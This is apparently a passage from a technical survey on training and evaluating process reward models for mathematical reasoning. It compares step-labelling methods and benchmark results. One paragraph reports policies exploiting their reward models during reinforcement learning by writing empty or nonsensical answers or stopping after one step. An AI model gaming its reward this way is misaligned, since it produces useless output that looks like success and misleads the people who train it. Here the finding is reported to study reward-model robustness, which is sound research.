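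### Keeping labels on which two completers agree

Wang and colleagues sampled continuations from a weak and a strong completer and kept only the steps where the two completers' hard labels matched. They compared the resulting labels with human labels on 50 problems from PRM800K, using eight continuations per step.

| Completers | Labels that match human ones |
|---|---|
| One weak (Mistral-7B) | 78.2% |
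| One strong (Qwen2.5-72B) | 83.4% |
| Two weak, where they agree | 82.3% |
| Two strong, where they agree | 85.6% |
| One weak and one strong, where they agree | 94.1% |

The best pair of a weak and a strong completer reached 95.2%, and adding more completers did not improve this significantly. Pairing them works because they make opposite mistakes. A weak completer seldom recovers from an error, so a step it succeeds from is probably sound, while a strong completer seldom fails from a sound step, so a step it fails from is probably wrong. Completers of similar strength tend to make the same mistakes, so checking whether they agree catches fewer errors.

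These percentages overstate how well the method labels steps. Only 12% of the labels in PRM800K are negative, so marking every step correct would score about 88% on the whole dataset if neutral steps count as correct. No single completer scored that high. The 94.1% also covers only the steps that passed the filter, and the discarded steps are probably the hardest to judge.

For problems with images, Wang and colleagues trained one PRM on 5,000 filtered samples and another on 300,000 samples labelled by ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. When choosing from eight candidate solutions on the MathVista test, the first PRM chose a correct one 75.2% of the time and the second 75.5%. Labelling the smaller set took 10 hours on eight GPUs (the processors that run language models), while the larger set took 20 days, about 45 times as long. The saving came entirely from using one-sixtieth as many samples,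 since each filtered sample took slightly more GPU time than an unfiltered one.

Filtering accounts for only part of this result. Without extra copies of the faulty solutions, 5,000 randomly selected samples gave 73.6% and 5,000 filtered ones gave 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for majority voting. So as few as 5,000 unfiltered samples beat majority voting by 2 points, and this test may not be sensitive enough to show much benefit from more data.

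### Choosing solutions and softening doubtful labels

Ding and colleagues save computation by choosing which solutions to label. Their method, SCAN, first samples 64 or 128 solutions to each problem and records the share with right answers, which they call the model's self-confidence. It then builds the training set from problems on which self-confidence is high:

- If a solution has the right answer, SCAN labels all its steps correct without further sampling. This saves 80 continuations on a ten-step solution.
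- If the answer is wrong, SCAN samples eight continuations per step until it reaches a step with no successes.

Completers tend to mark the error too late, so SCAN gives soft labels to the two steps before the marked error and a label of 1 to earlier steps. It divides each soft label by the completer's self-confidence (its success rate on the whole problem) and caps the result at 1, to adjust for how hard the problem is for the completer. For example, if the completer solves a problem 80% of the time but succeeds from a certain step in only two of eight attempts, that step's label is 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31.

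On ProcessBench, this denoising reduced the share of wrong error locations from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ding and colleagues put the compute required at 6% of that for ordinary Monte Carlo labelling. Their larger dataset, with 197,000 samples, took 374.5 GPU-hours, or about $750 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The human labels in PRM800K cost an estimated $200,000. PRMs trained on the two datasets found errors about equally well overall.

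To save computation, SCAN leaves out problems that the model seldom solves, which may be where feedback on steps would help most. Very easy problems can also be inefficient to use. The model made so few mistakes on GSM8K that collecting wrong solutions took more computation than on the harder MATH problems.

SCAN also can't detect faulty reasoning in solutions that reach the right answer, because it assumes they are flawless. In a sample of 60 errors, the resulting PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes but only 9 of 20 logical ones and 10 of 20 misunderstandings of a concept or formula.

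### Why labels may not suit another policy

A Monte Carlo label records how well one completer did from a step. Dividing by self-confidence adjusts for how often that completer solves the problem, but not for what it is good at. For example, a completer that is good at algebra may usually succeed after a step that puts a geometry problem into coordinates. A policy that is weak at algebra could fail from the same step, even if it solves as many problems overall.

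For a value critic, the completer should be the current policy, because a weaker model would undervalue steps that the policy could complete correctly, and a stronger one would overvalue steps that it couldn't. Relying on agreement between weak and strong completers is one way to make correctness labels depend less on the choice of completer.

A mismatch does less harm when the PRM only chooses among finished solutions. The labels in *MM-PRM* came from a policy built on InternVL2.5-8B, an open model that handles text and images. On the paper's own test, the PRM raised that policy's accuracy from 33.9% to 42.8%, and that of the 78-billion-parameter model in the same family from 42.2% to 48.8%. Models in one family may make similar mistakes, so an unrelated policy might benefit less.

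Reasoning models are especially poorly suited to this method because they routinely check and revise their own work. When Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as their strong completer, more than 98% of steps received a positive label, because the model usually reached the right answer even from a wrong step. Such labels are almost useless for locating errors, and the long continuations make them especially compute-intensive to collect.

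## Cheaper labels from judge models, likelihoods, outcomes and formal checkers

Human labels take expert time, and Monte Carlo labels require generating many long continuations. Developers have several cheaper options, each with its own typical errors. They can prompt a strong language model to check each step, or calculate labels from the probabilities a model assigns to answers or verdicts. They can also train only on whether final answers are right, or generate reasoning that a program can check.

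Many of the results below are F1 scores on ProcessBench, which requires a scorer to identify the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer that marks every solution correct gets 0. Unless stated otherwise, scores are averages over the benchmark's four problem sets.

### Judge models and the consensus filter

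Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo sampling and once by prompting a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check every step. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and compared both with PRMs trained on two public datasets. The table shows F1 scores on grade-school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH) and two olympiad-level sets.

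| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

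Judge labels gave much better results than Monte Carlo labels on olympiad problems, but worse ones on grade-school problems. They also made the PRM lenient. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 95.4% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 22.3% of flawed ones. The judge probably missed many subtle errors, so the PRM learned to accept them.

Labelling with a judge takes less compute than sampling continuations because the judge assesses a whole solution once. However, a judge with 72 billion parameters uses more compute per token than a small completer, which offsets part of the saving.

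The Qwen team then applied a consensus filter, keeping only solutions where the judge and Monte Carlo labels put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these solutions found errors far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

The filter reduces the amount of training data but not the amount of labelling, because every solution still needs both kinds of label. A developer with little compute could use the judge alone and expect similar results. Like the agreement check between two completers, the filter may remove many of the hardest cases.

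The accuracy of judge labels depends on the judge model, and judges have improved quickly. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, asked several models to find the first error in 100 synthetic logic arguments of seven to ten steps. GPT-4o found it 16% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 82.5%. Gemini classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly, but a single misjudged step can put the first error in the wrong place.

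*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) prompted four commercial models as judges on ProcessBench, and they scored between 79.8 and 84.9. The Qwen team's best PRM in the table scored 56.5. Human labels beat judge labels in that comparison, but a 2026 judge might change the result.

### Giving the judge a reference solution

Many training sets include a worked solution to each problem, which Monte Carlo labelling ignores except for the final answer. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, give this solution to the judge. For each step of a model's solution, the judge does the following in a single response:

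1. Find the relevant sentences in the problem, steps in the reference solution and other steps in the model's solution.
2. Explain whether the step is correct in light of them.
3. Name the type of error, if there is one, and mark the step right or wrong.

One step may match several reference steps, because two solutions rarely divide the work in the same way. It may also match none, so a valid solution by another method doesn't automatically fail. For each dataset, the researchers wrote five worked examples of this procedure by hand and gave them to the judge.

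The judge can be small. For SPARE, Rizvi and colleagues used Llama-3-8B both to write the solutions and to label them. SPARE used 2.3 times fewer tokens in total than labelling by tree search, which is a modest reduction. On ProcessBench, it needed about 16% as many training samples as the PRMs they compared it with.

SPARE's labels added little to what outcome labels already provided. When choosing among 20 solutions, a PRM trained with SPARE picked a correct answer on GSM8K 80.0% of the time, compared with 79.7% for an ORM. On MATH the figures were 20.9% and 20.2%, both below the 23.4% from majority voting. Weighting the vote by the PRM's scores raised accuracy to 24.1%, compared with 23.8% using the ORM's scores. The gain was larger on a test of spatial reasoning, at 43.7% against 41.7%.

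SPARE also needs good reference solutions. Rizvi and colleagues expect a mistake in a reference to affect only the steps that match it, but they tested the method only with clean references.

### Measuring how a step changes the likely answer

A language model can assign a probability to any given answer without writing out a solution. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use this to label steps. Their method, CPMI, measures how much a step raises the probability of the right answer compared with wrong ones. For a problem x, a step s and an answer a, let

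shift(a) = log p(a | x, s) − log p(a | x).

The step's score is the shift in log-probability for the right answer minus the average shift for several wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, its score is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. If it doubles the probability of all of them, perhaps because it only makes the model more likely to state a number, its score is 0.

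The wrong answers are essential. When Lee and colleagues used only the shift for the right answer, the PRM ranked a correct step above an incorrect one less than half the time (AUC 0.42, where 0.5 is chance). Using only the wrong answers gave an AUC of 0.73, and using both gave 0.77.

The researchers labelled 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset this way, using four wrong answers per problem and four versions of the prompt. CPMI took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than sampling eight continuations per step. The time saving is smaller because the model still has to score five answers under four prompts for every step.

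PRMs trained on CPMI labels scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, while those trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions scored 27.7. Both scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold for calling a step wrong separately on each test set. Even so, the CPMI model found the first error in only 17.5% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

CPMI labels for early steps are noisy, since the first line of a long solution seldom makes the final answer much easier to guess. Using Monte Carlo labels for the first step and CPMI for the rest raised the ProcessBench score to 36.8 and still took 70% less time. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced the CPMI labels in this mixture with random numbers, and the score fell to 18.7.

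CPMI needs a known, short final answer, so it doesn't suit proofs. It also measures how much a step influences the answer rather than whether the step is valid, so a step that guesses the right answer without justification would get a high score.

### Training without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues take solutions to mathematics problems and insert a plus sign after each correct step and a minus sign after the first wrong one. They then measure the probability that a general language model assigns to these marks. The method uses no step labels or answer keys.

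Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after the three steps of a solution. The four possible verdicts have these scores, before taking logarithms:

| First error | Score |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16 |

Choosing the verdict with the highest score amounts to ordinary judging with a one-symbol response. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on this by scoring about 13 solutions together in one long text. The marks on earlier solutions then serve as examples for later ones, so a set of verdicts scores well when the verdicts are consistent with each other. For N solutions with proposed first errors at steps j1, …, jN, the joint score is

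S = (1/N) Σn [log p⁻(n, jn) + Σt<jn log p⁺(n, t)],

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus sign after a given step. For a solution with no proposed error, the first term disappears and the sum covers every step.

Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM to propose error positions that get a high joint score. A bonus for spreading probability over several positions keeps it from concentrating on one too early. The trained PRM reads each solution separately, so joint scoring adds no computation when the PRM is used.

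Consistency alone can reward useless verdicts. The joint score was sometimes very high when every solution was judged to have its first error at step 1, or when every solution was judged to have no errors. The researchers added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the verdicts in a batch are of these two kinds.

They trained the PRM on the PRM800K solutions without their human labels, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both as the scoring model and as the starting point for the PRM. Training took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for the same PRM with human labels. The PRM averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, while the same language model judging solutions one at a time averaged 37.2. The paper's headline gain of "up to 15%" is the rise in accuracy on flawed Omni-MATH solutions, from 19% to 34%.

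In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised PRM picked a correct answer 60.1% of the time, and its counterpart trained on human labels did so 60.0% of the time. All ten PRMs compared scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test can't show whether the human labels made a difference.

The reinforcement learning results were more informative. With the unsupervised PRM as its only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.3% on three mathematics tests, compared with 43.2% when the reward came from an answer checker. Policies also took longer to exploit the unsupervised PRM than the human-labelled one. Training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed within 50 updates with the human-labelled PRM but ran to the end with the unsupervised one. A general 7-billion-parameter model eventually exploited both. With the human-labelled PRM, it began writing empty or nonsensical answers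 after about 30 updates. With the unsupervised PRM, it began stopping after one sensible step, but only after about 100 updates.

This method's weakness is that all its information comes from one language model. If that model consistently accepts a certain kind of invalid argument, joint scoring may make its verdicts more consistent without making them right.

### Deriving step rewards from outcome labels

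Outcome labels cost almost nothing when an answer checker is available. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) show how a model trained only on these labels can score every token. They call this model an implicit PRM.

The method uses two language models, a fixed reference model πref and a copy πθ that training will change. The reward for a whole solution y is

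r(y) = β log [πθ(y) / πref(y)],

where β is a positive constant. Training raises this reward for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. One version treats r as the log-odds that the solution is right and uses ordinary cross-entropy. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions.

The step rewards follow from the way language models assign probabilities. (The formulas leave out the problem, which comes before every token.)

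1. A model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The reward is therefore a sum over tokens, and token t contributes β log [πθ(yt | y<t) / πref(yt | y<t)]. This is the token's reward, and a step's reward is the sum over its tokens.
2. The rewards up to token t add up to qt = β log [πθ(y≤t) / πref(y≤t)].
3. Now let the reference model finish the prefix in every possible way z. The average of e^(r/β) over these continuations is Σz πref(z | y≤t) × [πθ(y≤t) πθ(z | y≤t)] / [πref(y≤t) πref(z | y≤t)].
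4. The factors πref(z | y≤t) cancel, and the probabilities πθ(z | y≤t) add up to 1. What remains is πθ(y≤t) / πref(y≤t).
5. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives qt = β log E[e^(r/β)], where E is the average over the reference model's continuations.

The score of a prefix is thus an exponential average of the rewards of all the solutions that could follow from it. Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation, but it gives the best continuations extra weight, so it always lies between the ordinary average and the maximum.

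With their setting of β = 0.05, it can be very close to the maximum. Suppose r is 0 for every right solution and −1 for every wrong one. A prefix that leads to a right answer half the time scores −0.03, one that does so 1% of the time scores −0.23, and one that never does scores −1. Averaging r would instead give −0.5, −0.99 and −1. An implicit PRM with this β therefore behaves more like one trained on hard Monte Carlo labels than like an estimate of the success rate.

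The derivation also holds for any two language models, even before training, when the two are identical and every token gets a reward of 0. It guarantees that the prefix scores are consistent with the model's own whole-solution rewards, but not that those rewards match the answer checker's results. Yuan and colleagues argue that qt may be more accurate than Monte Carlo labels because it lies between the soft and hard versions. But the soft and hard values in their proof also come from the model's own rewards, so the proof can't establish accuracy.

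The guarantee also does not cover the location of errors. A model trained on eight solutions per problem can fit the outcome labels by changing the probabilities of many different tokens, including those in the final answer.

The experiments show a similar pattern. On MATH, the DPO version chose a correct answer 50.4% of the time and the cross-entropy version 48.4%, averaged over three policies and samples of 4, 16 and 64 solutions. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions scored 47.8% and took 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version. Ranking solutions by the untrained reference model's probabilities gave 45.8%. Extra training on Monte Carlo step labels did not improve the results.

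Implicit PRMs are a cheap way to rank finished solutions, but they are poor at finding where a solution went wrong. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), an implicit PRM scored 23.8 on ProcessBench when the researchers used the total reward up to each step, and 25.4 when they used each step's own reward. All four of the Qwen team's PRMs scored higher.

Token rewards may also be too fine-grained for training agents. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that token rewards added noise and made training over several turns less stable, and that rewards for whole steps worked better. PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method, keeps updating an implicit PRM on new outcome labels as the policy changes.

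### Adding structure to outcome labels

Other methods make explicit assumptions about how errors in steps affect the final answer. *FreePRM* (2025) makes the simplest one. According to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, it provisionally labels steps by whether the final answer is right. Jia and colleagues assume that an error makes every later prefix wrong too, and have the model learn which step introduced the error.

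Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for repairs. For each step, their PRM predicts a break probability α, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability β, that it fixes an earlier error. If pt is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

pt = pt−1 (1 − αt) + (1 − pt−1) βt.

Suppose the reasoning is valid with probability 0.95 and the next step is a likely mistake, with a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0. The probability of validity then falls to 0.19. If the step after that has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, the probability of validity rises to 0.91. In the pencils problem, the wrong second line and the check after it would produce this pattern.

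Because each probability depends on the previous one, an outcome label on the last step also trains the predictions for earlier steps. Human labels keep the intermediate predictions realistic. Gan and colleagues used only 20% of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every human-labelled one. They took the outcome labels from a dataset that a judge model had filtered to reduce the number of solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

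Their PRM improved beam search by an average of 5.6% and reinforcement learning by 2.1% over the Qwen team's released PRM. Part of the gain may come from the newer Qwen3 model they started from. The method suits reasoning models, which often correct themselves. However, PRM800K contains no labels after the first error, so the repair probabilities depend heavily on outcome labels.

### Checking proofs with Lean

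A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so Monte Carlo and CPMI labels aren't available. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use it to label proofs in ordinary mathematical prose:

1. Give a language model a theorem and ask for a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence of prose and the matching Lean code. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proof.
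2. Run the Lean code. If a step fails, label the steps before it correct and that step and all later ones incorrect.
3. Have a second model read the error message and decide whether the mathematics or only the code is at fault. It may repair faulty code once. If the whole proof passes, it checks that the prose says the same thing as the code.
4. Train a verifier on the prose and the labels, without the code.

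From about 17,800 theorems, this produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. Claude models wrote the proofs.

A pass is much stronger evidence than a failure. If the code passes, the formal steps are valid and the remaining risk is that the prose differs from them, whereas the mathematics may still be sound when the code fails. In a blind check before the final filtering, another Claude model disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect.

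The team then removed proofs whose first failure was a type that usually indicates a coding problem, such as applying a rewrite rule in the wrong direction. Many doubtful labels remain. For each of the two most common types of mathematical error, the checking model classified 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound.

Even with these errors, the labels worked well on proofs. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model once on their data and once on PRM800K, with the same number of updates each time. The tests use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

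| Test | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (200 proofs from the same process) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad-level solutions) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (first errors) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM hardly helped on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The comparison also changes both the source of the labels and the kind of text. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train on the same proofs with labels from a judge model, so Lean's own contribution is unclear. Prompted commercial models scored 81.0 to 86.0 on Hard2Verify, still better than the trained verifier, though they cost more to run.

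The method can only start from theorems already stated in Lean. Two public collections supplied 98% of the final dataset, mostly in areas such as algebra, inequalities and number theory. Lean can't check whether an equation correctly represents a word problem or whether a document supports a claim.

### Planning problems

Planning problems offer exact labels in a much simpler world. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions and effects. One example is moving blocks into a given arrangement. A planning program can find the shortest solution from any state. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use this to give each action one of five labels:

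- 0 if the action is impossible in the current state
- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 if it has to be undone later
- 0.75 if it is useful but not part of any shortest plan
- 1 if it is part of a shortest plan

These labels combine correctness with progress. The first label describes an invalid step, and the others rank valid steps by how well they serve the goal.

At each state, the program tries several random actions, labels them, takes the best one and repeats the process. Fixed templates turn the actions into English. The method produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, using ordinary processors and no language model.

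Pisano and Navigli added the planning data to the training of four PRMs. The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench and on the non-mathematical parts of MR-Ben, which test error-finding in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

| Base model and original data | ProcessBench | With planning | MR-Ben | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
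| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 46.9 | 49.3 | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen team's released PRM | 73.5 | 73.6 | 28.2 | 31.8 |

The paper reports an average gain of 13.4% on ProcessBench, but this is an average of relative gains and comes mostly from the Math-Shepherd model, which had accepted nearly every solution before the planning data was added. On Omni-MATH, adding the data raised the share of first errors this model found from 4.0% to 13.6%, but lowered its accuracy on correct solutions from 96.7% to 79.7%. Some of its improvement may therefore come from reporting errors more readily.

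The gains outside mathematics are larger and appear in all four PRMs, which suggests that checking conditions and effects is a transferable skill. But the researchers compared each PRM with one trained on less data, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the planning problems and how much from the extra training.

A planning program can verify a step only when the problem lists every possible action and its exact effects. Few everyday problems come in this form, and Pisano and Navigli leave automatic translation from ordinary language into this form to future work. They also recommend mixing planning data with other sources, because their template sentences don't read like a model's normal reasoning.

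### Logic arguments with planted errors

Chi and Wang generate logic arguments in pairs, one correct and one with an error at a known step. They build the correct argument with a symbolic prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. They then change one step and use the prover to derive the later steps as if the changed step were true.

For example, suppose Ana is a courier, every courier has a badge, and anyone without a badge must sign in. The correct next step is that Ana has a badge. In the altered version, that step becomes "Ana has no badge", and the step after it is that she must sign in. Signing in follows from having no badge, so a PRM has to find the planted error and can't rely on a sudden break in the argument.

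The prover confirms that the altered conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. For errors such as using a rule backwards, it checks instead that the step breaks the rule's direction. A language model never has to judge whether the symbolic step is valid. The guarantee covers only the symbolic argument, and translating it into English can still introduce mistakes.

PRMs trained on these pairs helped most with logic. In best-of-8 selection on seven reasoning tests, the average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen2.5-7B. The best PRMs trained on mathematics reached 0.575 and 0.610 respectively, so the advantage over them was small for Qwen.

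Transfer to mathematics was weak. The Llama model's ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. More data might raise it further, but 19.2 is well below the 28.9 that the Qwen team got from Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. The planted errors come from a fixed set of templates, which can't include every mistake a language model makes, such as misreading a question or choosing an unsuitable formula.

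## Testing a process reward model on new problems, subjects and policies

Before relying on a process reward model (PRM), a developer needs to know whether it works on harder problems, in other subjects and on solutions from other policies. It also helps to know how much accuracy the PRM would lose with fewer training examples. Each question needs its own test that changes only one factor. To test the effect of difficulty, for instance, a developer could have one policy solve easy and hard problems in the same subject and have the same experts label both sets of solutions. Published tests rarely isolate one factor in this way, so a low score often has several possible explanations.

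### Harder problems: ProcessBench

ProcessBench, the test set by Zheng and colleagues, measures whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. In one problem, the task is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but its third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and the result is 28 instead of 152. A scorer gets credit here only if it flags the third step.

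If a scorer is right on a% of the flawed solutions and b% of the fully correct ones, its F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K found the first error in 53.1% of flawed GSM8K solutions and accepted 95.3% of correct ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 68.2, while their arithmetic mean is 74.2.

This PRM's F1 averages 56.5 over the four problem sets. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the average of the same four scores as 58.5, so the 11.9-point lead it reports for its own scorer should be 13.9 points.

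A PRM's strictness can change a lot while its F1 changes little. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a PRM in stages to make it approve fewer wrong steps. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, but its accuracy on correct ones fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. F1 fell only from 66.7 to 64.8, so both accuracies are worth asking for.

Every scorer in the table does worse on olympiad-level problems (the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH columns) than on grade-school ones.

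| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| She and colleagues' scorer | 80.7 | 76.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, as a judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
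| o1-mini, as a judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

These scores date from 2024 and early 2025. Soon afterwards, Duan and colleagues reached 75.0 with a 7-billion-parameter PRM, and 76.0 when they started from the Qwen PRM of the same size. By 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, trained on PRM800K, scored about as well on this test as the large commercial models they prompted as judges.

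Other things besides difficulty change from left to right in the table. Only 7 of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions end in the right answer, so a scorer that can solve the problem can usually detect the flaw from the final answer. On Omni-MATH, 259 of 759 flawed solutions end in the right answer, and for those the scorer has to find the error in the reasoning. Omni-MATH solutions are also longer, at about 8 steps compared with 5 for GSM8K.

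A PRM trained only on easier problems can become far too strict on hard ones. She et al. tested one trained on the three easiest of MATH's five levels. It accepted 71.0% of correct GSM8K solutions but only 25.1% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, perhaps because it treated unfamiliar arguments as wrong. This is a problem for the plan in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) to train PRMs on easy problems and use them to guide policies on harder ones. But the PRM used an older base model, so its training problems may not be the only cause.

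### Different kinds of error: PRMBench

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests PRMs on separate kinds of error, which ProcessBench groups together. Most of its 6,216 test cases and 83,456 step labels come from correct PRM800K solutions into which GPT-4o inserted errors. Eight of its nine categories cover redundant steps, circular reasoning, false statements, contradictions between steps, rules that don't apply in the domain, confident errors, missing conditions and statements altered to look right. The ninth tests whether a PRM accepts several different correct solutions to one problem.

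The benchmark's score combines F1 on wrong steps with F1 on correct steps. People scored 83.8 and random guessing 50.0. The best models, o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, scored 68.8. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 68.2, She and colleagues' scorer 66.8 and Math-Shepherd's PRM 47.0. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how today's models compare with people. The labels are also imperfect, as volunteers who checked a tenth of the cases found just over 92% of GPT-4o's changes correct and reasonable.

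Many PRMs marked nearly every step as correct. ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of correct steps accurately but only 21.2% of wrong ones. PRMs also missed more errors near the start of a solution than near the end, while the commercial judges performed about the same throughout.

Some of the low scores reflect a difference in definitions. A redundant step can be true, and such steps are usually labelled correct in PRM800K. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored only 50.4 on redundancy but 73.7 on false statements. ReasonEval-7B, built to judge redundancy as well as validity, scored 61.0 on redundancy despite a lower overall score.

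### Label quality and quantity

The Qwen team's comparison of label sources is the most detailed evidence on what makes a PRM generalise. The PRM trained on the team's 860,000 Monte Carlo samples had an F1 of 74.0 on GSM8K but only 19.4 on OlympiadBench. The table breaks down Zhang and colleagues' scores and adds their best-of-8 test, in which each PRM chose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The best-of-8 figures are average accuracies over seven test sets.

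| Source of labels | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, correct | OlympiadBench, flawed | OlympiadBench, correct | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd), 440,000 | 46.4 | 95.9 | 7.4 | 93.8 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team), 860,000 | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model, 860,000 | 44.0 | 99.0 | 24.7 | 97.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators, 264,000 | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

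On olympiad problems, the Monte Carlo PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data approved almost everything, while the one trained on the Qwen team's data rejected most correct solutions and still placed most errors at the wrong step. A likely reason for the latter's failures is that completers often miss the correct answer on hard problems even when they start from a sound step, so the PRM learned to treat difficulty as a sign of error.

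Only the Monte Carlo and judge labels for the 860,000 solutions allow a direct comparison, because there the problems and solutions are the same. The human labels differ in several other ways:

- They cover only MATH problems, and a GPT-4 model wrote the solutions.
- OpenAI chose most of those solutions because they had fooled an earlier PRM, so they probably contain more instructive errors than a random sample.
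- ProcessBench uses human judgements of correctness as its standard. This suits a PRM trained on such judgements better than one trained on success rates.

Qwen models wrote 69% of the ProcessBench solutions, which favours PRMs trained on the Qwen team's own data, because that data also consists of Qwen solutions. The PRM trained on human labels for GPT-4 solutions still did better, which makes its lead more convincing.

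Adding more Monte Carlo labels barely changed the score. The PRMs from the team's first trial, which used 3 to 4 million solutions, scored 40.2, almost exactly the same as the PRM trained on 860,000 solutions.

The amount of data seems to matter more once the labels are reliable. After consensus filtering, the 860,000 solutions produced a PRM only about as good as the one trained on judge labels. The same filter kept well over a million solutions from a pool of millions, and the released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5. The larger pool also included solutions from newer models, so the extra data may not explain the whole gain.

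Giving a judge the reference answer can make its step labels worse. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that a judge with the answer tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in those that didn't. Labels from repeated votes on each step without the answer gave a ProcessBench score of 67.5, compared with 66.4 for labels made with it. The difference is small, but the result means a developer can do without an answer key.

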